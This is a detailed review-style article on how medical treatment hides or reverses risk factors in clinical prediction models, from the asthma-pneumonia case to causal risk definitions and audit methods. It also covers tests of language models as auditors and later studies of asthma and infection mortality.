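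Including treatment among a model's inputs and then setting it to "no" can give a misleading estimate of a patient's risk without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular disease based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure tablets, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the entry for tablets lowers her predicted risk to 8%, as if the tablets were harming her. A more likely explanation is confounding by indication. People often take the tablets because of earlier high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is not included in the model. Training the model only on people who don't take the tablets would give a similarly misleading 8%.

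### Four risks for one dialysis patient

The choice of risk can change the answer a great deal even when nothing reverses. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, followed 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they estimated four different ten-year risks from the same patients:

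| What the risk describes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Dying, if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |
| Dying, if transplants continue as in recent years | 43% |
| Dying before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Either dying or receiving a transplant | 95% |

The first row is a risk under a stated treatment, and its range comes from four methods of estimation. Of the four rows, van Geloven and colleagues consider only this one suitable for informing a decision about whether to give a transplant. The others depend on how surgeons allocated transplants in the past. But a patient wondering about the waiting list might well want the 34%, and a health service planning dialysis capacity might want the 95%, since it implies that only 5% of such patients will be alive and still without a transplant after ten years. The model used only age and type of dialysis, so these figures are illustrations and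 not clinical advice.

Published models often leave readers to guess which risk they are getting. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a review of 16 models that predict death among dialysis patients:

- Five stopped following patients at transplantation, which implicitly aims at the risk without a transplant. None of the five explained this.
- Three counted deaths after transplantation.
- Three left out patients who later received a transplant, although nobody can know at the start of dialysis who those patients will be.
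- Five did not say how they had handled transplants.

A doctor who reads "50%" from one of the last five models cannot tell whether to compare it with the 43% or the 59–62%.

Van Geloven and colleagues suggest specifying only the treatment that the decision is about and leaving stable background treatments as usual care. For the decision whether to admit a patient with pneumonia, a model could predict the risk at home and the risk in hospital, assuming the usual antibiotics in each setting.

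### High risk and high benefit

Even the right untreated risk does not say how much a treatment would help. The benefit is the difference between two risks:

benefit = (risk without the treatment) − (risk with the treatment)

In the invented hospital, intensive care lowers risk by 14 percentage points for patients with asthma and 8 points for the others. It removes a similar proportion of the risk in both groups, 70% and 67%, so the group with the higher untreated risk benefits more. Ranking patients by untreated risk would therefore put them in the right order for intensive care, but ranking them by risk under observed care would not.

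Real intensive care may sometimes fit this pattern. Grieve, O'Neill and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients*, studied 4,596 patients who were getting worse on ordinary wards. They used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects who gets a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. The estimated reduction in deaths was larger for patients over 75 and for the more severely ill.

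The patients at highest risk may not benefit most when a treatment works much better for some patients than for others. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer has a 60% risk of dying from pneumonia without intensive care and a 57% risk with it. This patient has by far the highest risk in the example, but intensive care would lower it by only 3 percentage points. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which relying on prognosis could mislead a doctor. Patients with fast-growing lung tumours tend to die sooner, so a doctor might withhold palliative radiotherapy because they seem unlikely to live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours are more sensitive to radiation, so these patients may benefit most.

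Hospital admission can also harm patients. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous, particularly for people with weakened immune systems, and that low-risk pneumonia patients are safer at home. An admission model therefore has to identify people a hospital stay would harm as well as people it would save.

Several studies have compared choosing patients by risk with choosing them by estimated benefit. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Treating people with a systolic pressure of at least 130 lowered their cardiovascular risk by an estimated 1.65 percentage points on average. Treating everyone for whom a statistical model predicted a benefit lowered it by an estimated 9.36 points. This large gap may shrink in new patients, because a group selected for high estimated benefit will tend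 to look good on the same estimates.

The difference was smaller in *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, a 2025 modelling study of Chinese adults. Among people who qualified for statins only because of high risk, doctors would have to treat 33 to prevent one cardiovascular event. The figure was 26 among those who qualified only because of high expected benefit, and 22 among those who qualified on both grounds. In this study, risk was a useful but imperfect guide to benefit.

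In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of ranking patients in actual practice. The 9,266 patients lived in Washington State and were on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. All were in the top 30% for predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. Community health workers and other staff contacted patients to offer help with medication, appointments and housing. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by risk, while another switched to ranking them by how much the help was likely to reduce their hospital use. The switch was associated with 92.4 fewer visits and stays per 1,000 member-months (95% confidence interval 72 to 113).

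Staff did not know which method had produced their lists, which makes the comparison more credible. But the assignment of clinics wasn't random, and several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provides the service and is paid out of the savings. The study tested benefit ranking only among people already at high risk, so it doesn't show that risk scores are unnecessary.

Estimating benefit is harder than estimating risk because benefit is the difference between two risks, and errors in either one affect it. In the invented hospital, the 7.4% comes from 500 patients and has a standard error of about 1 point. The 20% comes from only 50 patients, so the estimated benefit of 14 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 25. If every patient with asthma had received intensive care, there would be no untreated patients to compare them with. This would violate positivity,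 the condition that patients of every kind had some chance of receiving each treatment being compared.

For this reason, choosing patients by risk sometimes works about as well. Arno and Demeester (2025), in *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records*, cite research in which it performed competitively when benefit closely tracked untreated risk, or when samples were too small to estimate benefit well. These results concern untreated risk, so they do not justify using a model that predicts risk under observed care when care differs as much as it does in the asthma case.

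### Does a prediction model have to be causal?

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters for everyday prediction models. Van Amsterdam and colleagues take a strict view, arguing that a model for treatment decisions is valuable only if using it improves those decisions, and that accuracy cannot establish this. An ordinary model's predictions are based on doctors making the same choices as before, but the reason for giving doctors the model is to change those choices. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also point out that a model could satisfy every item on the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models and still harm patients.

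Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when such harm occurs in a simple case. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now they use a model to choose which one of two groups to treat. The change harms patients if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits, or gives it to a group that the treatment harms. This condition does not involve the model's accuracy on past data. The model's AUC can even rise after the change, because if doctors stop treating patients with a poor prognosis, more of those patients die, which makes the original predictions look better.

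Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, think such warnings can go too far. Rajeev Krishnadas and colleagues had written that non-causal prediction models "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse", a conclusion that Seyedsalehi and colleagues call "overstated and misleading". They say a prediction model is meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, and its inputs need not cause that outcome. Such estimates can help doctors explain a prognosis and help researchers select patients for trials.

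They also defend using ordinary predictions to guide care. If a treatment works on average, it makes sense to offer it to people at high risk under current care. Their example is OxMIV, which estimates the one-year risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness. A clinician could respond to a high score by offering more frequent appointments, treatment for substance misuse or help with unstable housing.

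The two sides agree on more than these quotations suggest. Seyedsalehi and colleagues accept that deciding whether to treat a patient, or which treatment to use, requires causal methods. They also want every model to specify how its predicted risk relates to treatment, citing van Geloven and colleagues' 2020 framework in support. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether a high risk under observed care is enough reason to offer someone extra help.

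The invented hospital suggests that it often is, provided the help is extra. Suppose the hospital gains 100 intensive-care places and follows the ordinary model, giving them all to the group with the higher observed risk, the patients without asthma. This prevents 8 deaths, which is better than leaving the places empty. But giving 50 places to the patients with asthma who currently miss out and 50 to patients without asthma would prevent 11.

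Now suppose that the hospital gains no places and moves its existing ones to the group with the higher observed risk. Deaths rise by 63 among the 450 patients with asthma who lose intensive care and fall by 36 among the 450 patients who replace them, a net increase of 27. Programmes like the one built around OxMIV could face the same problem if staff time is limited, because more appointments for patients with high scores may mean fewer for patients who have stayed well because of regular appointments.

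The best-known examples of ordinary models causing harm are mostly near misses or thought experiments. No doctor used the pneumonia neural net on patients, and the radiotherapy example is hypothetical. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a British study of COVID-19 deaths in which current smoking appeared protective, probably in part because the model also included respiratory diseases that smoking causes. The researchers warned against interpreting this causally, but the result almost led France to exclude smokers from policies that shielded vulnerable people. These cases suggest that the danger is real, but they don't show that it is common. Such harm would also be easy to miss, because an accuracy check can't detect it.

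In at least one study, the choice of risk made little difference. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) studied 710 men with prostate cancer in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months. The researchers trained one model that ignored surgery. They then simulated what would have happened if nobody had had surgery, and trained a second model on the simulated patients. The two models predicted the spread of cancer in that simulated group about equally well, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.84 and similar calibration.

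This result is only mildly reassuring. The estimated effect of surgery on the spread of cancer was uncertain, and the data were compatible with no effect. In the simulation without surgery, deaths from other causes also rose from about 12% to 15%, which left fewer men alive for the cancer to spread in. Removing the prostate is unlikely to prevent that many of these deaths. Surgeons had more probably chosen healthier men in ways that the data did not fully record, which would bias the simulation. The asthma case is also more extreme, because the treatment was very effective and was given very unevenly.

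Seyedsalehi and colleagues also point out that causal predictions have their own problems, which the prostate study illustrates. These predictions require data on everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and no one can confirm from the data that nothing is missing. They are also harder to check, because nobody observes how the same patient would have fared under each treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept an accurate ordinary model if researchers can run a cheap trial that gives only some groups of doctors access to it and tests directly whether it improves patients' outcomes. Where such a trial would be too expensive, impractical or unethical, they prefer a model that predicts risk under each treatment, because its effect on decisions is easier to foresee.

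## Finding reversed risk factors in a trained model

Checks of AUC and calibration can miss a reversed risk factor, so someone has to look for it. A thorough search goes in this order:

1. Before anyone sees the trained model, doctors write down whether each feature should raise or lower the risk.
2. The model's builders inspect the curve or coefficient for every feature and compare it with the list.
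3. They flag wrong signs, dips in risk near the values where treatment usually starts, jumps at round numbers, and low risk for patients who did not have a particular test.

A flag is only a reason to investigate, since treatment is one of several possible causes.

### Expected directions

The list should come first because people can explain almost any curve once they have seen it. If chest pain lowers the predicted risk, a doctor will soon think of a reason. A few lines of a list for pneumonia might look like this:

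| Feature | Expected effect on the risk of death | Care that could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Higher | Early intensive care |
| Systolic blood pressure | Higher when the pressure is low | Fluids and drugs that raise the pressure |
| Creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) | Higher when creatinine is high | Dialysis |
| Sodium in the blood | Higher below 135 or above 145 mEq/L | Replacement of water and salts |
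| Pleuritic chest pain | No firm expectation | Earlier arrival at hospital |

The third column helps the builders decide where to look for dips. Doctors who have no firm expectation for a row should leave it open, as in the last row.

Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, suggests a looser approach of training an intelligible model and looking at what it learned, because "the model will surprise you". This can catch problems nobody thought to list, and a team can do it after checking the list.

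Caruana also advises keeping suspect features in the model during the search. If the builders drop asthma before training, the low death rate of patients with asthma can show up in a correlated feature, such as the number of diseases, where nobody would recognize it.

### Reading the curves

For a yes/no feature, the reader compares the score with the feature to the score without it. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the pneumonia data, a history of asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and chest pain by more than 30%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, asthma lowers it to about 8%. A difference that small is easy to miss among 46 features unless someone has already noted that asthma should raise the risk.

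In a GA2M, the reader also has to check the two-feature terms. Caruana points out that a model can divide one effect between terms in many ways. An effect of 10 could be stored as 10 and 0, or as 100 and −90, with identical predictions. GA2M training puts as much as it can into the one-feature curves, but later adjustments can undo this. The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients aged 105 than for patients aged 95. When Caruana's team smoothed the age curve, the problem seemed to disappear, but smoothing a curve can push its details into the two-feature terms.

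### "Death by Round Numbers"

The study by Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues first appeared as a preprint called *Death by Round Numbers* (2022). Of the studies discussed here, it is the most systematic search for dips and jumps in clinical risk curves.

Suppose the untreated risk of death rises smoothly with some laboratory value, and doctors start an effective treatment at a fixed threshold. The observed risk drops suddenly at the threshold if they follow it strictly, or peaks around it and then declines if they follow it loosely. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight versions, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of a threshold. A sudden drop suggests that some patients just below the threshold would also have benefited from treatment.

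They then looked for these shapes in four datasets. One was the pneumonia database from the 1980s. The other three were successive versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations. They trained generalized additive models built from decision trees, which can represent sudden jumps, and applied two automatic tests:

- **Jumps:** The program replaces a step in the curve with a sloping line and measures how much worse the model then fits the data.
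- **Dips:** The program looks for places where a rising curve starts to fall. It ignores curves that are lowest in the middle, because a normal healthy range usually explains those.

Training on 100 random resamples gave a confidence interval for each result. The software directory Ecosyste.ms lists both tests as part of ebm_utils, a free Python package.

| Measurement | Data | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
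| Blood urea nitrogen (another sign of kidney trouble) | Pneumonia | Rises steeply from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays flat up to 80 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Jumps as the pressure falls below 80 mmHg |
| Creatinine | Pneumonia | Falls above 5 mg/dL |
| Creatinine | Newest MIMIC | Peaks at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls sharply |
| Sodium | All three MIMIC versions | Falls above 150 mEq/L, and is lower above 155 than at 145 |
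| Age | All three MIMIC versions | Jumps at 80; earlier jumps at 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out over time |

To connect the dips in risk with treatment, Lengerich and colleagues plotted how often patients in the newest MIMIC data received different treatments at each laboratory value. Water and salt replacement became more common at about the sodium level where risk began to fall. Continuous dialysis became much more common at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. They conclude that treatment made severe cases safer than moderate ones, and that moderate cases might benefit from more treatment.

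This is better evidence than the shape of a curve alone, but it is still only a match between two curves. A patient on long-term dialysis can also have very high creatinine, which in that case does not indicate a new crisis. For the pneumonia data, the treatment explanation is based on the shape of the curves. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data could cause some of the jumps and that only prospective studies could establish the causal link.

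Some jumps come from data processing. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports a sharp drop in risk in the oldest MIMIC data when a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen was exactly 332. Doctors usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. A model built from smooth curves could not represent the drop and underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values. Model builders should check whether a value was used to fill in missing data before attributing a jump to treatment.

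### When the test predicts better than its result

The drop at 332 reflects a decision not to order a test. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much such decisions reveal about patients' survival. They studied 272 common laboratory tests and all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year, and checked which patients were recorded as alive three years after that year ended.

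After adjustment for age, sex and race, merely having a test on record was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, including routine check-up tests such as cholesterol, were associated with better survival.

The time of the test also mattered. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, survival was higher even when the count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors seldom test someone at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient.

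Agniel and colleagues compared models that used a test's result with models that used its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test). For 174 tests, at least one of the two models predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of those tests (68%).

These models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so the study does not show that timing would predict better than results in a model with many features. Some of the timing effect may be biological, since certain laboratory values vary over the day. But the study is strong evidence that data on test orders reflect doctors' judgements.

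In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

A model can learn that a missing test means low risk. This is often true in old records, where a doctor had examined the patient and seen no need for the test, but it is dangerous to assume for a new arrival who has not been tested yet. The list of expected directions should include an entry for "not measured", and the model should treat missing values as a separate category. Nobody can check the effect of missing values in the pneumonia database, because it codes them the same way as normal values.

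The builders can also train a second model using only which tests were ordered and when. If it predicts nearly as well as the full model, much of the full model's accuracy may come from doctors' decisions. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a recent study of a model based on 39 laboratory measurements, includes control analyses that measure how much testing patterns contribute to the model's predictions.

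### Explaining neural nets and boosted trees

Neural nets and large collections of decision trees have no curves to read. Post hoc explanation methods are meant to describe such models after training. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when one feature is set to the same value for every patient, across a range of values. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, giving each feature a positive or negative share.

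These methods can reveal a simple reversal. The researchers could have checked the effect of asthma on the pneumonia neural net's predictions by predicting every patient's risk twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the averages. They could have done the same for all 46 features in an afternoon.

But an average can hide a reversal that affects only some patients. If asthma lowered predicted risk among the young and raised it among the old, the two effects could cancel out. Changing one feature at a time also creates unrealistic patients, such as someone who has asthma but a disease count of zero. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that partial dependence plots can be particularly misleading when features are strongly related.

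In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on models deliberately trained to rely on misleading signals. The methods were ineffective when the user did not already know the signal, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that score each feature's importance sometimes also pointed to a misleading signal that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a paper from the same year, is more optimistic, and its subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting such signals.

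The study's blurred backgrounds are very different from hospital records, where every feature has a name. The study is most relevant to reversals that nobody suspects. Even a perfect explanation describes only the model, so it might show that asthma lowers the predicted risk but not whether intensive care is the reason.

### Checks by language models

Because reading dozens of curves is tedious, researchers have tried using large language models to do it. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia model as text and asked for a ranked list of surprises. GPT-4 pointed out that risk fell at very high creatinine levels and suggested more aggressive care as one possible reason. But it also described the fall in risk as blood pressure rose as surprising, when that pattern is expected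 because low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign. Asthma was not among the six features it listed as most surprising.

GPT-3.5, an older language model, listed five surprises in a pneumonia model it had not been given, including that smokers died less often. This is a good reason to check every reported problem against the predictive model itself.

A much stronger test came in November 2026 with Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. In eight copies, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could request predictions but could not see how the model worked. The prompt named the kinds of problem to look for but did not mention that any had been planted.

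GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect, 0.29 in log-odds. Liu and Yang did not reverse factors with effects below 0.25, and the asthma effect in the pneumonia data is only about 0.22. Their results therefore don't show that such an audit would catch the asthma problem.

There were also many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these were real steps in the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of unaltered models.

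A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws. To find reversals, it took a list of ten established risk factors and reported any that lowered the predicted risk on average. This automates the procedure of writing down expected directions first, and it would catch the asthma effect if asthma were on the list. The comparison was uneven because Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing which kinds of flaw they had planted. Their earlier study on simulated networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), also found that language models performed about as well as good scripts, and that access to a network's weights gave them no advantage. For known risk factors, a script is cheaper and more reliable. A language model may be more useful for features that nobody listed, but neither study tested one on kinds of flaw that the prompt did not name.

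### Reversals that do not show

The most serious limit of any such search is that treatment often weakens a risk factor's apparent effect without reversing it. Suppose that only 60% of the patients with asthma in the invented hospital got intensive care, instead of 90%. Of these patients, 11.6% would die, compared with 10.8% of the other patients. Asthma would appear to raise the risk by less than 1 percentage point, although the true difference without intensive care is 8 points. The sign would match the list, so nobody would flag it, but the model would badly understate the danger of sending these patients home.

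Blood urea nitrogen may be a real example. In the oldest MIMIC data, risk rose sharply between 20 and 35 mg/dL and then levelled off. In the newest data, the whole effect is small. Lengerich and colleagues think better treatment is the likely reason. The newer curve gives a model builder less warning that high values might be dangerous without that treatment. As care becomes more consistent, the dips and jumps in risk curves that reveal its influence will tend to disappear.

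Correlated features can make a risk factor look reversed even when treatment has nothing to do with it. Suppose kidney failure adds 1 to the log-odds of death and two blood tests both detect it almost perfectly. A model could give each test a score of 0.5, or give one 1.5 and the other −0.5, and its predictions would barely change. The test with the negative score would look like a reversed risk factor, but changing both tests together, as kidney failure does, would show the correct total of 1.

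A surprising sign can also be correct. Pleuritic chest pain, for example, may mark milder cases of pneumonia. But many surprises are noise. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered stroke models, and Liu and Yang could confirm only 11% of them in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of features.

### Is an intelligible model enough?

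Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should build interpretable models instead. Caruana likewise insists that an expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients. The asthma case supports both of them, since the researchers noticed the reversed risk factor in a readable rule. A GA2M's curves are also exact, whereas SHAP only approximates a complex model.

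But people can still miss some reversals in an intelligible model. In the 1990s, the pneumonia researchers could read their logistic regression but did not notice the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease. The later readmission model had thousands of features, far more than most doctors would have time to examine.

Different kinds of intelligible models can also disagree about a feature's effect. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of model on data about criminal reoffending. One showed almost no effect of race, while others with similar accuracy showed a clear effect. The model that showed almost none concentrates on a few strong features, so it can attribute the effect of race to other features correlated with it. A model could hide an asthma effect in the same way. Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread the effect over all relevant features, as the standard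 explainable boosting machine does.

Using an intelligible model still makes sense when it predicts about as well as a black box, as it did for pneumonia, because it makes reversed risk factors easier to find. But Caruana does not present it as a complete solution, and leaves it "up to the user to figure out what's really going on".

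## Testing whether treatment explains the reversal

The doctors on the pneumonia project thought that intensive care explained the low death rate of patients with asthma, but the project's papers report no test of this idea. Later studies of people in hospital with serious infections have often found that those with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Some of these studies recorded details that the pneumonia papers do not report, such as when symptoms began, who went to intensive care and which drugs patients were taking. They help to separate the effect of treatment from other explanations, although most of them concern influenza or COVID-19 rather than ordinary pneumonia.

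### Six explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive care | Patients with asthma go to intensive care more often than equally ill patients without it | Severity on arrival; time and type of treatment |
| Earlier arrival | The gap shrinks among patients who have been ill for the same number of days | Date of first symptoms |
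| Admission of milder cases | People with asthma enter hospital more often, but are no less likely to die when everyone in the community is counted | Severity on arrival; people treated at home |
| Younger age | The gap disappears among patients of the same age | Age |
| Inhaled steroids or another biological effect | The gap remains among equally ill patients who get the same care | Prescriptions; blood tests; ideally a trial |
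| Coding | The gap shrinks when the asthma diagnosis comes from records made before the illness | Earlier records from family doctors |

Coding could create a false gap if hospital staff record asthma less reliably in the sickest patients. A patient who arrives unconscious can't mention having asthma, and a clerk summarizing a long, complicated stay may leave it out. Some patients with asthma who died would then count as patients without it.

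Several of these explanations could be true at once. Age is the easiest to check, and it can't be the main reason for the pattern in the pneumonia model, because the GA2M has a separate curve for age and asthma still lowered the predicted odds of death by 20%.

### Pneumonia patients in Switzerland and Spain

The largest gap in death rates between pneumonia patients with and without asthma comes from a study of every Swiss hospital, *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease* (Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues, 2014). It used national records of adults admitted with pneumonia between 2002 and 2010, and matched 2,700 patients with asthma to 2,700 without chronic lung disease by age, sex and month of admission. In hospital, 1.4% of the patients with asthma died, compared with 4.8% of the others. The patients with asthma had about 72% lower odds of death,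 a much bigger difference than in the American pneumonia data.

The matching rules out age as the explanation, but the Swiss database has no data on smoking, steroids, intensive care or the severity of the pneumonia. All the other explanations therefore remain possible, and Dusemund and colleagues call their results "hypothesis generating".

Dusemund and colleagues indirectly tested whether early attention explained why asthma looked protective. People with heart failure also see doctors often and have reason to seek help quickly when they become breathless, so if prompt care explained the asthma result, heart failure might look protective too. Instead, 12.5% of the 7,084 pneumonia patients with heart failure died, compared with 9.4% of their matched controls. The researchers took this as a sign that something other than early attention protects patients with asthma.

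That conclusion is too strong, because heart failure is a common cause of death. Prompt care could have saved many of these patients and still left their death rate above that of the controls. Dusemund and colleagues also point out that doctors may mistake pneumonia for worsening heart failure and start the right treatment late. The check shows only that regular contact with doctors is not enough to make every chronic disease look protective.

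They also argue that the patients with asthma were, if anything, in worse general health than the controls, because they averaged 1.7 on the Charlson index, a score for other illnesses, compared with 0.7 for the controls. But the usual version of that index adds one point for chronic lung disease, including asthma, so asthma itself could account for the whole difference.

Suppose asthma has no effect on the risk of death, and the gap arises only because doctors admit extra patients with asthma who are in no danger of dying. These extra patients would have to make up about 71% of all admitted patients with asthma to lower the group's death rate from 4.8% to 1.4%. Yet patients with asthma as their only chronic lung disease made up just 2.4% of the Swiss pneumonia admissions, which seems low if doctors admitted them so freely. Either the admission of milder cases explains only part of the gap,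 or the hospitals often failed to record asthma.

*Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) had better clinical data but far fewer patients with asthma. It followed 4,079 people with pneumonia in Spain over 12 years, of whom 139 had asthma. Those 139 were younger (57 on average, compared with 66) and less likely to smoke. They also had less severe pneumonia on arrival, according to two standard risk scores and a measure of how well oxygen was reaching the blood. Both scores count age, but the oxygen measure does not, so the patients with asthma were less ill as well as younger.

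Their mortality was similar to that of the other patients. This contradicts the Swiss result only weakly, because 139 patients are too few to measure a death rate well. If the true rate were 5%, about seven would die, and chance could easily make it three or eleven. The Spanish data support younger age and milder illness as partial explanations for any raw gap between the two groups.

### Was there enough extra intensive care?

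Model builders can check whether a treatment explanation is large enough to work before they try anything more complicated. If patients with and without asthma would otherwise face the same risk, then:

gap in death rates = (difference in the share treated) × (reduction in risk from treatment)

The Swiss gap is 3.4 percentage points. If intensive care lowered the risk of death by 10 points, the share of patients receiving it would have to be 34 points higher among those with asthma to explain the gap. If asthma also makes pneumonia more dangerous, the difference would have to be larger. In the invented hospital, which sent 90% of patients with asthma and 15% of the others to intensive care, the difference was 75 points, easily large enough.

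Real differences seem to be much smaller. *Risk of adverse outcomes in patients with underlying respiratory conditions* (Bloom, Drake and colleagues, 2021) provides the best direct evidence, from 75,463 COVID-19 patients in British hospitals. Patients with asthma were more likely to receive critical care than patients without lung disease, even after adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity on arrival. So doctors did treat them differently, as the intensive-care explanation requires.

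But the difference was modest. Among patients aged 16 to 49, 24.1% of those with asthma and 21.7% of those without it received critical care, according to figures collected in *Effect of Preexisting Asthma on the Risk of ICU Admission* (2022). Even if every extra admission had saved a life, the death rate would have fallen by only 2.4 percentage points.

The same review lists ten COVID-19 studies that reported both intensive care and deaths. If intensive care were what protected patients with asthma, they should die less often in the studies where they received more of it. But in eight of the ten, patients with asthma had either higher rates of both intensive care and death than other patients, or lower rates of both. These are raw percentages from very different hospitals, but they suggest that intensive care mostly reflected how ill the patients were.

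Data from the 2009 influenza pandemic also fit the intensive-care explanation poorly. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* (Bramley, Skarbinski and colleagues, 2013) compared 137 American patients with asthma and 336 without it. Five of the patients with asthma died (4%), compared with 32 of the others (10%). Yet fewer of the patients with asthma went to intensive care (28%, compared with 34%), and fewer needed a ventilator. *Patterns of systemic and local inflammation in patients with asthma hospitalised with influenza* (Jha, Dunning and colleagues) reported a similar difference among 133 British adults, with 15% of those with asthma needing ventilation, compared with 37.6% of those without it.

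Treatments other than intensive care could also matter. In the American influenza data, 61% of patients with asthma received oral or intravenous steroids, compared with 29% of the other patients. These steroids are a standard and effective treatment for asthma attacks. A model builder who looked only at intensive care would miss this large difference in treatment on ordinary wards.

We can't learn from these studies how American hospitals treated patients with asthma and pneumonia in 1987. The doctors on the project may have described their own hospitals correctly. But their explanation depends on a large difference in care, and the newer studies don't show one for intensive care.

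### Earlier arrival

Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues (2012), in *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, tested several explanations against each other in one dataset. They studied 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals during the 2009 pandemic, including 385 with asthma. Their outcome combined death with admission to intensive or high-dependency care. It occurred in 11.2% of patients with asthma and 19.8% of the others, an odds ratio of 0.51. (An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds for patients with asthma.)

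The patients with asthma looked at least as ill as the others when they arrived. More of them were breathless (58% against 31%) and more needed oxygen (36% against 26%), while pneumonia was about equally common in the two groups. But they had come to hospital sooner, with about 65% arriving within four days of their first symptoms, compared with 53% of the others.

Myles and colleagues then added possible explanations to a regression one at a time and kept those that moved the odds ratio at least 10% closer to 1. Inhaled steroids taken before admission, early arrival and steroids given in hospital met this threshold, but age, antiviral drugs and antibiotics given in hospital did not. Myles and colleagues conclude that inhaled steroids and early arrival explained most of the association.

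Their results support a weaker conclusion. They had said in advance that the odds ratio should come close to 1 if treatment fully explained the association, but it rose only from 0.51 to 0.62. The association was no longer statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.05 includes both the original odds ratio and 1, which would mean no association. Arrival times were also missing for 29% of patients.

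Perhaps the most useful explanation proposed is that patients with and without asthma were in hospital for different reasons. A virus can set off an asthma attack in someone whose infection is fairly mild. That person arrives very short of breath, gets steroids and inhaled drugs, and often recovers quickly. An equally breathless patient without asthma may have badly damaged lungs. If this is right, an analysis that carefully adjusts for breathlessness and oxygen would still compare unlike patients. The explanation would also be a poor reason to send people with asthma home, because an untreated attack can be fatal.

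### Comparing patients within intensive care

If asthma still appears protective among patients who all received intensive care, that doesn't rule out differences in treatment as the reason.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, made such a comparison. They used 2,469 patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the Boston intensive-care records in MIMIC:

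| | Patients | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 2,327 | 34.4% |
| Stable asthma | 125 | 21.6% |
| Asthma attack | 17 | 35.3% |

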